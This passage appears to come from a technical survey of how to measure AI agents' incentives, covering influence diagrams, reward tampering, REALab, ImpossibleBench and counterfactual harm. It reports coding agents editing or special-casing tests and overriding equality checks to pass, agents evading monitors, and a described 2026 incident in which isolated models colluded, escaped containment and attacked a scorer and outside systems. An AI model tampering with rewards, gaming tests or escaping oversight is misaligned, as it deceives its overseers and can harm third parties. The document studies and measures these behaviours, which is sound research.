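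The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters lower the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns of this change switches to left, which is evidence that its choice is a decision aimed at the cheese.

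The general procedure works as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold all the others fixed, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut off the downstream effects of the first one's variable. If the second mechanism still responds, the variable may matter for its own sake.
3. Cut off the downstream effects of the responding variable instead. If its mechanism stops responding, it was adapting in order to achieve something.
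4. Label variables that adapt in this way as decisions, and the variables they adapt to for their own sake as utilities.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of them are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenters can set each variable by any deterministic rule based on its direct causes. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not run the procedure on a trained system.

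For the small container diagram, the procedure would use ten variables, the five nodes and a mechanism for each. If each variable had only two settings, there would be 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations in which nine variables are fixed and the tenth is observed. Each combination would need many runs, and the agent would have to learn about every changed rule. Kenton and colleagues note that most trained reinforcement-learning policies don't adapt to such changes without retraining. A language model can respond to some of them if it reads about them in its prompt or notices them in the container, but its response may not be optimal.

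An arrow is much easier to establish than its absence. Experimenters can draw an arrow after finding one clear difference between two settings, but to leave one out, they have to compare both settings of one variable under all 256 combinations of the other eight. Even then, a finite number of runs can only show that any effect is small. The path criterion requires some arrows to be truly absent, which such experiments can't establish in a container.

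A correct diagram of the variables can still be misleading. Everitt and colleagues analysed a system that recommends posts and could earn more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They suggested rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original preferences. This removed the incentive, because no path from the choice of posts to the reward ran through the changed opinions. They warned that the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on opinions.

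Kenton and colleagues show that you can't tell from the diagram whether this condition holds. If the designers train the click model on past behaviour, the way opinions respond to posts affects the rule that computes the reward. The recommender's policy then adapts to how its posts change people, even though the diagram doesn't include that path. They conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only when no mechanism influences the mechanism of a non-decision variable.

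The same problem could arise with MONA. Suppose the designers retrain the approval model every week on data about which actions led to high scores. In the diagram of a single run, approval doesn't depend on later states. Over many weeks, however, the approval model learns to approve whatever produces high scores, including hacks.

A mistake about which parts of a system make decisions can also hide an incentive. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards. If a diagram represents only the critic as a decision-maker, it has no path from the critic's decision through the environment to its utility, so the criterion indicates no incentive to influence the environment. But the actor and critic together do try to influence it, and a diagram that represents them as a single agent correctly admits the incentive.

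A single mechanism intervention can still give useful evidence. An evaluator could run the coding agent 100 times with the tickets on the nearly full disk that the tests use, and 100 times with the tickets on a separate disk. If the agent deleted the tickets in 30 runs of the first set and 2 of the second, the difference would be 28 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. That would be good evidence that it deletes tickets to make room for the tests. If it deleted none in either set, the result would apply only to this agent in these conditions. The incentive could still exist, because the definition concerns optimal policies and this agent may not have thought of deleting the tickets.

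### Diagrams written by a language model

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw the diagram, because drawing one by hand for every task would take too long. The model receives the task and the list of possible actions, and builds the diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. A program turns the diagram into text and puts it in the agent's prompt, with instructions to consider the consequences of each action. The model may revise the diagram after each step.

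The method made agents safer in the researchers' tests. One test, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 cases in which an agent in a Docker container receives harmful code or a request to write it. The table compares a basic prompt, a prompt with an instruction to look for risks, and the diagram method.

| Model | Refused: basic | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Attack succeeded: basic | Attack succeeded: safety prompt | Attack succeeded: diagram |
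|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 70% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 73% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 64% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 73% | 60% | 52% |

The diagram method had the best results for all four models, though more than a third of attacks succeeded against each. It also roughly tripled the cost of each action. Revising the diagram helped most when the risk appeared during the task. On a benchmark of phone tasks, revisions raised the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 37 to 80 per cent. On RedCode-Exec, where the harmful code is usually in the request, the rate barely changed.

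These results support using a diagram as a prompt, but not as reliable evidence about incentives. The program that checks each diagram detects structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but not false or missing arrows. A model that failed to account for disk space would omit the arrow from the tickets to the score. The diagram would pass the check, and the path criterion would wrongly exclude an incentive to delete the tickets. This kind of mistake is a real concern because Liu and colleagues found that language models often omit side effects when they simulate tools.

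Hahm and colleagues compared their method with other prompts and with diagrams that the model never revised. Neither comparison tests whether the arrows are correct, and the improvement may come simply from making the agent think longer about risks. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams depend on what the model already knows. Malicious instructions hidden in the environment sometimes caused Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add incorrect nodes.

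The utilities also differ from those in an incentive analysis. Hahm and colleagues prompt the model to include utilities for safety as well as for completing the task, so a diagram may contain a utility called "Illegal action". These safety utilities describe what the agent should optimize for. The coding agent's score depends only on the tests, so a diagram with safety utilities would describe a different agent's incentives.

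### Verdicts for the container

The path criterion is exact where the designers have removed every path, as with MONA's training objective or a read-only mount that the agent can't undo. It then rules out a control incentive without any transition probabilities, provided that the other mechanisms don't depend on one another in the way Kenton and colleagues describe. For most of the container, it shows only that an incentive is possible, which is correct but gives the evaluator almost nothing to act on.

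Testing whether the coding agent adapts to a changed mechanism is a **substitute**, because the test measures one agent's behaviour, while the definition covers all optimal policies. A diagram written by a language model is also a **substitute**, because it is based on the model's assumptions about the container.

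## Reward tampering when the reward code is part of the environment

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The coding agent would do this by rewriting the test script so that it always writes 1. This is impossible in a standard Markov decision process, because the reward function is a fixed mathematical function outside the environment. In the container, the reward function is a file on the same machine as the program the agent has to repair, and its output depends on many other files. To tell whether the agent tampered, somebody must first decide which of those files make up the reward function.

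### A reward function that can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the decision process so that the reward function can change during a run. The first version of their paper appeared in 2019. They write Θ\* for the intended reward function and Θₜ for the implemented one at time t. The agent observes the reward R(sₜ; Θₜ), but the designers care about R(sₜ; Θ\*). The model also includes the probability of each possible next version of the implemented function:

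P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ\*, sₜ, aₜ)

The action aₜ appears because the agent may change the function, and Θ\* appears because users may correct the function towards what they meant.

The designers also assume conditions under which they expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

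The paper's example is a gridworld where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, though the designers want only diamonds there. Two parameters set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and each switches between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on its tile. They start out reversed, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, both parameters change to their intended values. The agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

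With one rock and one diamond in the world, the agent has these options:

| What the agent does first | Reward per rock | Reward per diamond | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around the user | 1 | −1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visits the user | −1 | 1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Sets both parameters to 1 | 1 | 1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything. Walking around the user also counts as tampering, even though the agent changes nothing, because it avoids a correction the designers relied on.

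### Code, feedback and inputs

Tampering with the reward function includes changing its code or the feedback that people use to train or update it. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering separately, as a case where the function stays the same but the agent falsifies the information it receives. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like taping small pictures to a camera lens.

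They also distinguish tampering from gaming. An agent games a reward function when it reaches a state that the function mistakenly rewards, without interfering with the function or its inputs.

| Behaviour | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Changing the code | Rewriting the test script so that it always writes 1 |
| Changing the feedback | Filing a false ticket that persuades the designers to relax the test |
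| Changing the inputs | Replacing a results file that the script reads |
| Gaming | Making the program return the right amount only for the test's own numbers |

One proposed remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then withhold reward from an agent that had just added fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward that policy alone. They add that such a function would have little practical use, since the designers could implement the policy directly. A second remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. This has the same problem as belief-based AUP, because a language-model agent has no explicit belief to use.

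### Scoring future states with today's reward function

The main remedy for tampering with the function itself is current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises

Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), summed over t = k + 1 to m

where m is the last step. Under the remedy, the agent instead maximises

Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ), summed over t = k + 1 to m

The only change is from Θₜ to Θₖ. The agent evaluates every future state with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a plan that only changes the function.

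| Plan | Score from the script as it will be | Score from today's script |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the rounding | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the script to always write 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remedy requires forecasts of future states, because to fill in the last column the agent must predict what the repository will look like after each plan and apply today's script to that prediction. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an implementation that learns a transition model and a reward function from data and then optimises the policy entirely inside those models.

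In the container, the evaluator can get the forecast for a single plan by running the plan in a fork and then applying a saved version of the script to the resulting repository. Searching for the best plan takes the agent much more computation, because ten candidate commands at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences to run. A language model could predict the results with less computation, but it would probably omit some of the side effects.

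The agent's future behaviour also matters, because it may follow a different reward function later. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the remedy. One agent takes that change into account when planning, so it has a reason to preserve its current reward function. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and collects rocks. The other agent plans as if it would keep the same objective for the rest of the run. It neither avoids the user nor steps on the parameter tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. A coding agent of the second kind would have no reason to stop the designers from installing a better test script.

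The proof for this second agent makes two assumptions that are doubtful in the container. The first is that the reward function affects the rest of the environment only through the agent's actions, but if the script is in the repository, the nightly job reads it and may describe it in the report. The second is that the reward for a future state doesn't depend on the reward function in force then. The full state of the container includes the script, so a test that checks every file in the repository would give a different result after the agent changed the script. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging each case separately.

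### Where the reward function ends

Everitt and colleagues write that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". To identify it, one also has to know which part of the environment counts as the implemented reward function and which conditions the designers expected to hold.

Suppose somebody relabels the gridworld's parameter tile for rocks as a polishing machine that makes rocks valuable to customers. All the states, transition probabilities and observed rewards stay the same, but using the tile is now part of the job instead of tampering.

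The designers label the tiles in the gridworld, but nothing in a container is labeled this way. The reward function could be the test script alone, or the script together with the tests and the libraries they load. It could also include the Python interpreter, or even the whole machine, since a full disk or a wrong clock can change the score.

The next table compares two of these choices. Under both, the agent must leave everything inside the boundary unchanged. The library sets a default rounding rule that both the billing program and its tests use.

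| Action | Boundary: the script | Boundary: the script, tests and libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the test to expect the wrong amount | Input tampering | Function tampering |
| Special-case the test's numbers in the program | Arguably input tampering | Gaming |
| Correct the default rounding rule in the shared library | No tampering | Function tampering |

If the script is the whole reward function, its input is a list of which tests passed and which failed. Editing the test changes how that list relates to correct rounding, so it is input tampering. Special-casing is also input tampering, because the test then passes whether or not the program rounds other amounts correctly. If the boundary is widened to include the tests, the input is the program itself. Special-casing is then gaming, because the reward function receives the special case unaltered and still gives it a high score.

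The library is the hardest case. Correcting its default rule makes the program round properly, so under the narrow boundary the agent has repaired the fault. Any effect on other programs that use the library is a side effect, not tampering. Under the wider boundary, the same correction changes part of the reward function and violates the condition.

A wider boundary protects more of the process that computes the score but forbids more legitimate repairs. If the boundary includes the whole machine, even the correct repair to the billing program counts as tampering, so the designers have to draw it more narrowly.

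Current-reward-function optimisation has the same difficulty, because the designer has to specify what the saved copy of today's reward function includes. If the copy includes the script but not the libraries it uses, a change to a library can still raise the predicted score.

### REALab and decoupled approval

Two DeepMind papers from 2020 tested tampering experimentally. In one, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built *REALab*, a 3D world where an agent collects apples. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't reach, but REALab delivers it only through objects in the world. For example, the distance between two blocks represents a number, so the agent can change its reward by pushing a block.

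The formal version separates the feedback the designers' program supplies from the feedback the agent receives. If the agent asks about k and the true feedback is d, the agent receives c(s′, k, d), where s′ is the next state and c is a corruption function. In REALab, Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the difference between the value written to a pair of blocks and the value later read from them.

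This measure works because the researchers decided in advance where the boundary lies between the reward process and the rest of the environment. The agent can move the blocks, but it can't edit the program that determines what to write. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real boundaries are often imperfect. For example, enlarging the text on a user's screen usually doesn't affect feedback, but it does if it hides part of a survey. They also had no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism working.

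Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test a training method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and it learns only from the approval.

Suppose the agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. It chooses each action half the time.

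| Action the agent learns about | Feedback if it asks about the action it takes | Average feedback if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With a separate query, tampering raises the feedback for both actions equally, so the agent still learns to prefer work. The proof relies on the assumption that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback for every possible query.

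The results below are for a task in which the agent could collect small apples, then unlock a door to a large one. They cover the agents trained with policy gradients and three comparison agents.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
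| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training each action on approval alone, as MONA later did for language models. Decoupling removed the remaining difference from the secure channel. The detector ended 98 per cent of episodes for an agent that hadn't trained against it. After training against it, an agent moved the blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46 per cent of episodes.

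The assumption of equal corruption doesn't hold in the container. If the agent makes the script always write 1, every program gets the same score and the agent can't learn which is better. If it edits the test to expect a wrong amount, the edit raises the scores of wrong programs and lowers those of correct ones. Uesato and colleagues point out that no method can learn under every kind of corruption. Their proof covers only the simple kind, which excludes most edits to test code.

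### Tests that contradict the specification

More recent work on coding agents mostly avoids defining tampering and instead measures whether agents exploit their tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tasks that nobody can complete honestly, because at least one test in each task contradicts the written specification. The agent's instructions give the specification priority over the tests.

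For example, a specification might require the coding agent's program to round 2.675 to 2.68, while the altered test accepts only 2.67. No program can satisfy both, so any program that passes the test must violate the specification. The evaluator can establish this without asking how the agent would have scored with an honest solution.

Zhong and colleagues altered tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different result from the same call. The researchers used a language model to write the changes and made 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source projects, and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that passed with the original repair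 or with no repair.

The agents could read and change the tests, though their instructions told them not to. The results for GPT-5 show how much the rate depends on the task and the instructions:

| Altered tasks | Instructions | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
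| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The option to ask for help also reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models are about a year old or more, so the figures are weak evidence of current models' rates.

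The agents used four methods: they edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tests' inputs, counted calls so that identical calls could return different results, or changed how their program's values compare with others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of the passes that the researchers classified. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of theirs.

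The last method shows how difficult it is to draw a boundary around the tests. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string, so the test's comparisons with two different strings both succeeded. The test file was unchanged, but in Python the values being compared can define what "equal" means, so part of the test's check was running inside the program under test.

Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them but left other exploits available. Hiding the tests reduced the rate of exploits to nearly zero but also worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks. Language models used to monitor the agents' transcripts detected 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case that a monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues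 couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The measure doesn't need a boundary because it counts every pass, regardless of which file the agent changed. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish tampering from gaming. It counts only successful exploits, so an agent that tried to edit the tests and failed would score zero. The rate also applies to tasks with no honest solution, and an agent that cheats on half of them may cheat much less often when it can do the task properly.

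### Planted exploits and second scorers

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure exploits in tasks that agents can complete honestly. Some plant an exploit and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, where a program can detect its use with certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves solutions or hidden tests where an agent in a container can find them, to simulate an accidental leak. Each recorded access is real, but the agent may use other exploits that the program doesn't check for, so the measured rate is a lower bound.

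Another approach is to score the result twice. In the 38 benchmark tasks of *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read a scorer in its workspace and in some settings edit it. An independent evaluator in a separate container recalculates the result on data the agent never had. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rate on tests the agent can use and the pass rate on held-out tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a misleading shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in the held-out part. *BAITBENCH* also cites a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, who found that agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of ordinary episodes.

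A second score resembles the REALab measure, since both compare the feedback the agent produced with feedback it couldn't affect. But someone still has to decide what to copy into the second container. Suppose the evaluator copies only the final repository and adds the original tests and libraries:

| Action | Score in the agent's container | Original tests in a fresh container | Held-out tests in a fresh container |
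|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the rounding in the program | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Edit the test | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Special-case the test's numbers | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Correct the rule in the shared library | 1 | 0 | Fail |

The original tests detect the edited test, but only the held-out tests detect the special case. Both sets also fail the agent that corrected the library, because its repair was not copied from the first container. Copying the library as well would give that agent credit, but it would also give credit to an agent that had altered the library to make every comparison succeed. Choosing what to copy again sets the boundary of the reward function.

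A gap between the scores can also appear when the agent has not tried to exploit the tests. Its program may pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones because the agent overlooked a case.

### The July 2026 incident

All these measures assume that the evaluator knows which systems the agent can reach. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

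Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

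Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, because nobody could exploit the target program in the specified way. The agents responded by looking for a general way to deceive or tamper with the scorer. ImpossibleBench creates impossible tasks on purpose.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and check whether they had used the intended method. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents still spent a lot of effort on ways to alter their records. An accurate influence diagram would have had no path from the check to the score, because the check didn't exist. The path criterion would correctly have ruled out an incentive to deceive the check, but it wouldn't have predicted what the agents did.

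A model of this evaluation with one agent, one sandbox and one target program would have left out the other agents, the shared infrastructure and Hugging Face. A state diff of a single sandbox would not have shown the damage. It is also unclear whether the break-in counts as tampering under the formal definition, because learning how a scorer works doesn't change the reward function, its feedback or its inputs, even if the agent attacks another company to do it.

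METR bases its account of the motive on the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity.

### Verdicts for the container

The definition of reward-function tampering is **inapplicable** to the coding agent's container until somebody states which files make up the reward function and which conditions the agent must preserve. The verdict can then be **exact** for conditions about files. If the system logs every write to the script and the tests, the log shows whether the agent changed them. Counting different files as part of the reward function may change the verdict on the same action.

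An evaluator can get an **estimate** of current-reward-function optimisation by running a few plans in forks of the environment and scoring the results with a saved copy of everything inside the boundary. If the evaluator uses a language model's forecast instead of running the plans, the result is a substitute rather than an estimate.

ImpossibleBench and the comparisons between two scorers are indirect measures of reward tampering. ImpossibleBench shows that an agent obtained a score its work didn't deserve, and the comparisons show that two scores disagree, but neither result distinguishes tampering from gaming.

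## Counterfactual harm and what would otherwise have happened

An agent can harm someone without changing its reward function. Counterfactual harm measures how much worse off a person is after an agent's action than they would have been, in the same case, if the agent had taken a default action such as doing nothing. Repeated forks of a sandbox give only average outcomes, and two actions with the same average can cause different amounts of harm.

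### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the idea with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have survived without it.

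To calculate how many, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes each variable from its causes and a noise term. In this example, the noise consists of three independent facts about a patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Suppose a patient has died after treatment 2. One can work out what would have happened without treatment in three steps:

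1. Infer the noise, a step known as abduction. Only allergic patients die after treatment 2, so this patient was allergic. The death reveals nothing about robustness, which keeps its probability of 0.5.
2. Change the action from treatment 2 to no treatment, and leave the noise as it is.
3. Recompute the outcome. An untreated patient recovers if robust, so this one would have recovered with probability 0.5.

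Therefore, 10 per cent of patients given treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.5) die from it but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 causes no harm, because anyone who dies after it was resistant to it and not robust, so they would also have died untreated.

The general definition is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)), summed over all outcomes y\*

Here a is the action taken, x is the circumstances that the action can't affect, and y is the outcome. Y_ā is the outcome that the default action ā would have produced in this case, and U measures how well off the user is. The "max" counts only the outcomes in which the user would have been better off with the default action. Before the agent acts, the expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

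Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, so both gain 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but one that maximises U − λh, with λ above zero, prefers treatment 1.

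In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment effect by 2 per cent. This result assumes that a single noise term determines how a patient would respond to every dose. The trials behind the model can't test that assumption, because they show each patient's response only to the dose received.

### The lost report

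The same difficulty arises in the container. Suppose the nightly job fails half the time, leaving no report, whether or not the agent runs a particular command. An evaluator makes 1,000 forks with the command and 1,000 without it, and finds the report missing in about 500 of each. The table shows three ways the chance events in the world with the command could be related to those in the world without it.

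| Noise in the two worlds | Missing either way | Missing only if the agent acts | Missing only if it doesn't | Present either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opposed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a report is worth 1 and a missing one 0, the third column gives the expected harm, which is 0, 0.25 or 0.5. Each row could describe a real machine. The noise is identical if the job fails when a remote server is down and the command has no effect on that server. It is independent if the command makes the job connect again, with a new chance of failure. It is opposed if one of two disks is broken at random and the command switches the job from one disk to the other.

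In every row, the report is missing half the time, whether or not the command runs. More forks can't tell the rows apart, because each fork shows the outcome either with the command or without it, and the rows differ only in how those two outcomes are paired.

Richens and colleagues derive a broader result from this kind of ambiguity. If an agent's objective depends only on its action, the circumstances and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do, then there is some change in the environment after which pursuing the objective leads to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. Harm is needless when another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The proof uses environments with the same averages but different harms. The objective ranks the actions identically in all of them, so it ranks them wrongly in at least one. The theorem assumes that the user's utility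 depends to some degree on outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It does not show that such environments are common.

### When averages are enough

Experiments still put limits on the expected harm. For a loss that either happens or doesn't, Richens and colleagues use an upper bound: the expected harm can't exceed either the probability of the loss after the action or the probability of avoiding it under the default. Their equation for benefit and harm also implies a lower bound. Because benefit is never negative, the expected harm is at least as large as the increase in the probability of the loss.

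| Loss if the agent does nothing | Loss after the command | Lowest possible harm | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bounds are far apart for the lost report, but they are equal when the loss never happens without the agent. Nothing else in the coding agent's container deletes tickets, so ordinary forks are enough to measure the harm to the ticket history. The ambiguity is serious only for losses that are also fairly common when the agent does nothing. For those, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing h with the upper bound, which may make the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

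### Copies that share their random numbers

Richens and colleagues point out that one can measure counterfactuals directly in a simulation whose noise is known. The same is true of a fully deterministic sandbox that is copied completely, including its clock, random-number generators and all inputs. Such a copy has only one possible future if the agent does nothing. An evaluator who saved the state before the command can therefore run the copy with no action from the agent and see whether the report would have survived.

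Ordinary containers fall short of this because process timing, network delays and hardware noise vary between runs. An evaluator can replace these with numbers from a pseudorandom generator and give both copies the same seed, so that both receive the same sequence. This makes the comparison repeatable, but the original container had no seed, so an evaluator who makes the copies share one is choosing a row of the lost-report table by convention.

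Starting both copies from the same seed may not pair their outcomes the way the evaluator intended. Suppose the random sequence begins 0.3, 0.8, and a job fails when it draws a number below 0.5. In the no-op copy, where the agent does nothing, the job draws 0.3 and fails. In the action copy, the agent's command first draws 0.3 to name a temporary file, so the job draws 0.8 and succeeds. Over many seeds, the outcomes in the two copies are independent, even though each pair shares a seed. If each program had its own generator, with the same seed in both copies, the job would draw the same number in both and the outcomes would be identical.

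If the original programs drew from a seeded generator, their code determines how the copies share random numbers. Otherwise, the evaluator should state how the copies share them and check whether sharing them differently changes the answer.

### What the agent itself would have done

Some counterfactual questions are about the agent's choice. For example, if the coding agent deleted the tickets while the disk was nearly full, we can ask whether it would have deleted them in that run had the disk been half empty. Repeated runs with a half-empty disk show how often the agent deletes tickets, but that rate is not conditioned on what it did in the original run.

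Using that information requires a model of the randomness in text generation. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the Gumbel-max model, the program adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token then has exactly its usual probability of being picked. One can keep the same random numbers, change the prompt and see which token is picked instead.

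Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that the Gumbel-max model works badly for agents. If the language model picked a token, the random number drawn for that token was probably high, so the method raises the token's probability in the new situation too. But the token may mean something else there. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion. Because the agent made the cautious choice with the bear, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability that it would have made the reckless choice with the lion.

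Some invented probabilities illustrate the size of the effect. The agent faces the bear (option 1) with probability 0.2, hides (option 2) with probability 0.5 and runs (option 3) with probability 0.3. With the lion, option 2 has probability 0.4, and options 1 and 3, both cautious, have probability 0.3 each.

| What the agent does about the lion | Ignoring the bear | Same noise for each token | Same noise for each kind of action |
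|---|---|---|---|
| Faces it | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Acts cautiously | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The last column applies the Gumbel-max rule to the labels "cautious" and "courageous" instead of to option numbers. This is the idea behind abstract counterfactuals, which Pona and colleagues calculate as follows:

1. Give the observed action a label that describes its meaning in its situation, and infer the noise behind the label.
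2. Apply that noise in the new situation to get a probability for each label.
3. Turn the labels back into actions. The probability of action a′ given label y′ in situation s′ is P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′), averaged over the labels from step 2.

The labels can come from experts, a trained classifier, or a second language model that sorts the outputs into groups. The method needs only samples from the agent's language model, so it also works for models whose internal scores are secret.

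### How far to trust abstract counterfactuals

Pona and colleagues prove that their method is consistent with experiments. Averaging the counterfactual probabilities over all the noise that could have occurred gives the ordinary probabilities for the new situation. The table passes this test. The agent is cautious with the bear in 80 per cent of cases, and in 75 per cent of those it is cautious with the lion. In the other 20 per cent it faces both animals. Its overall probability of caution with the lion is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, which matches the ordinary probability. But all three rows of the lost-report table would also pass, so consistency can't show which counterfactual is right.

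The equations also have a gap, because they update only the label's own noise. If the situation and the action already determine the label, it has no noise of its own, and the equations return the ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The shift in the last column requires the further assumption that labels follow the Gumbel-max rule.

This matters for the tests on MACHIAVELLI, the text adventures that Overman and Bayati also used, because the benchmark's annotations give each choice a fixed label. In one scene, a small language model chose an action that caused physical harm. Abstract counterfactuals then raised the probability of the harmful options in another scene, while the token method raised the probability of the option with the same number as the original choice. The method must have relied on some additional assumption to produce that shift. Pona and colleagues report results for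 only selected scenes from this benchmark and give no overall figures.

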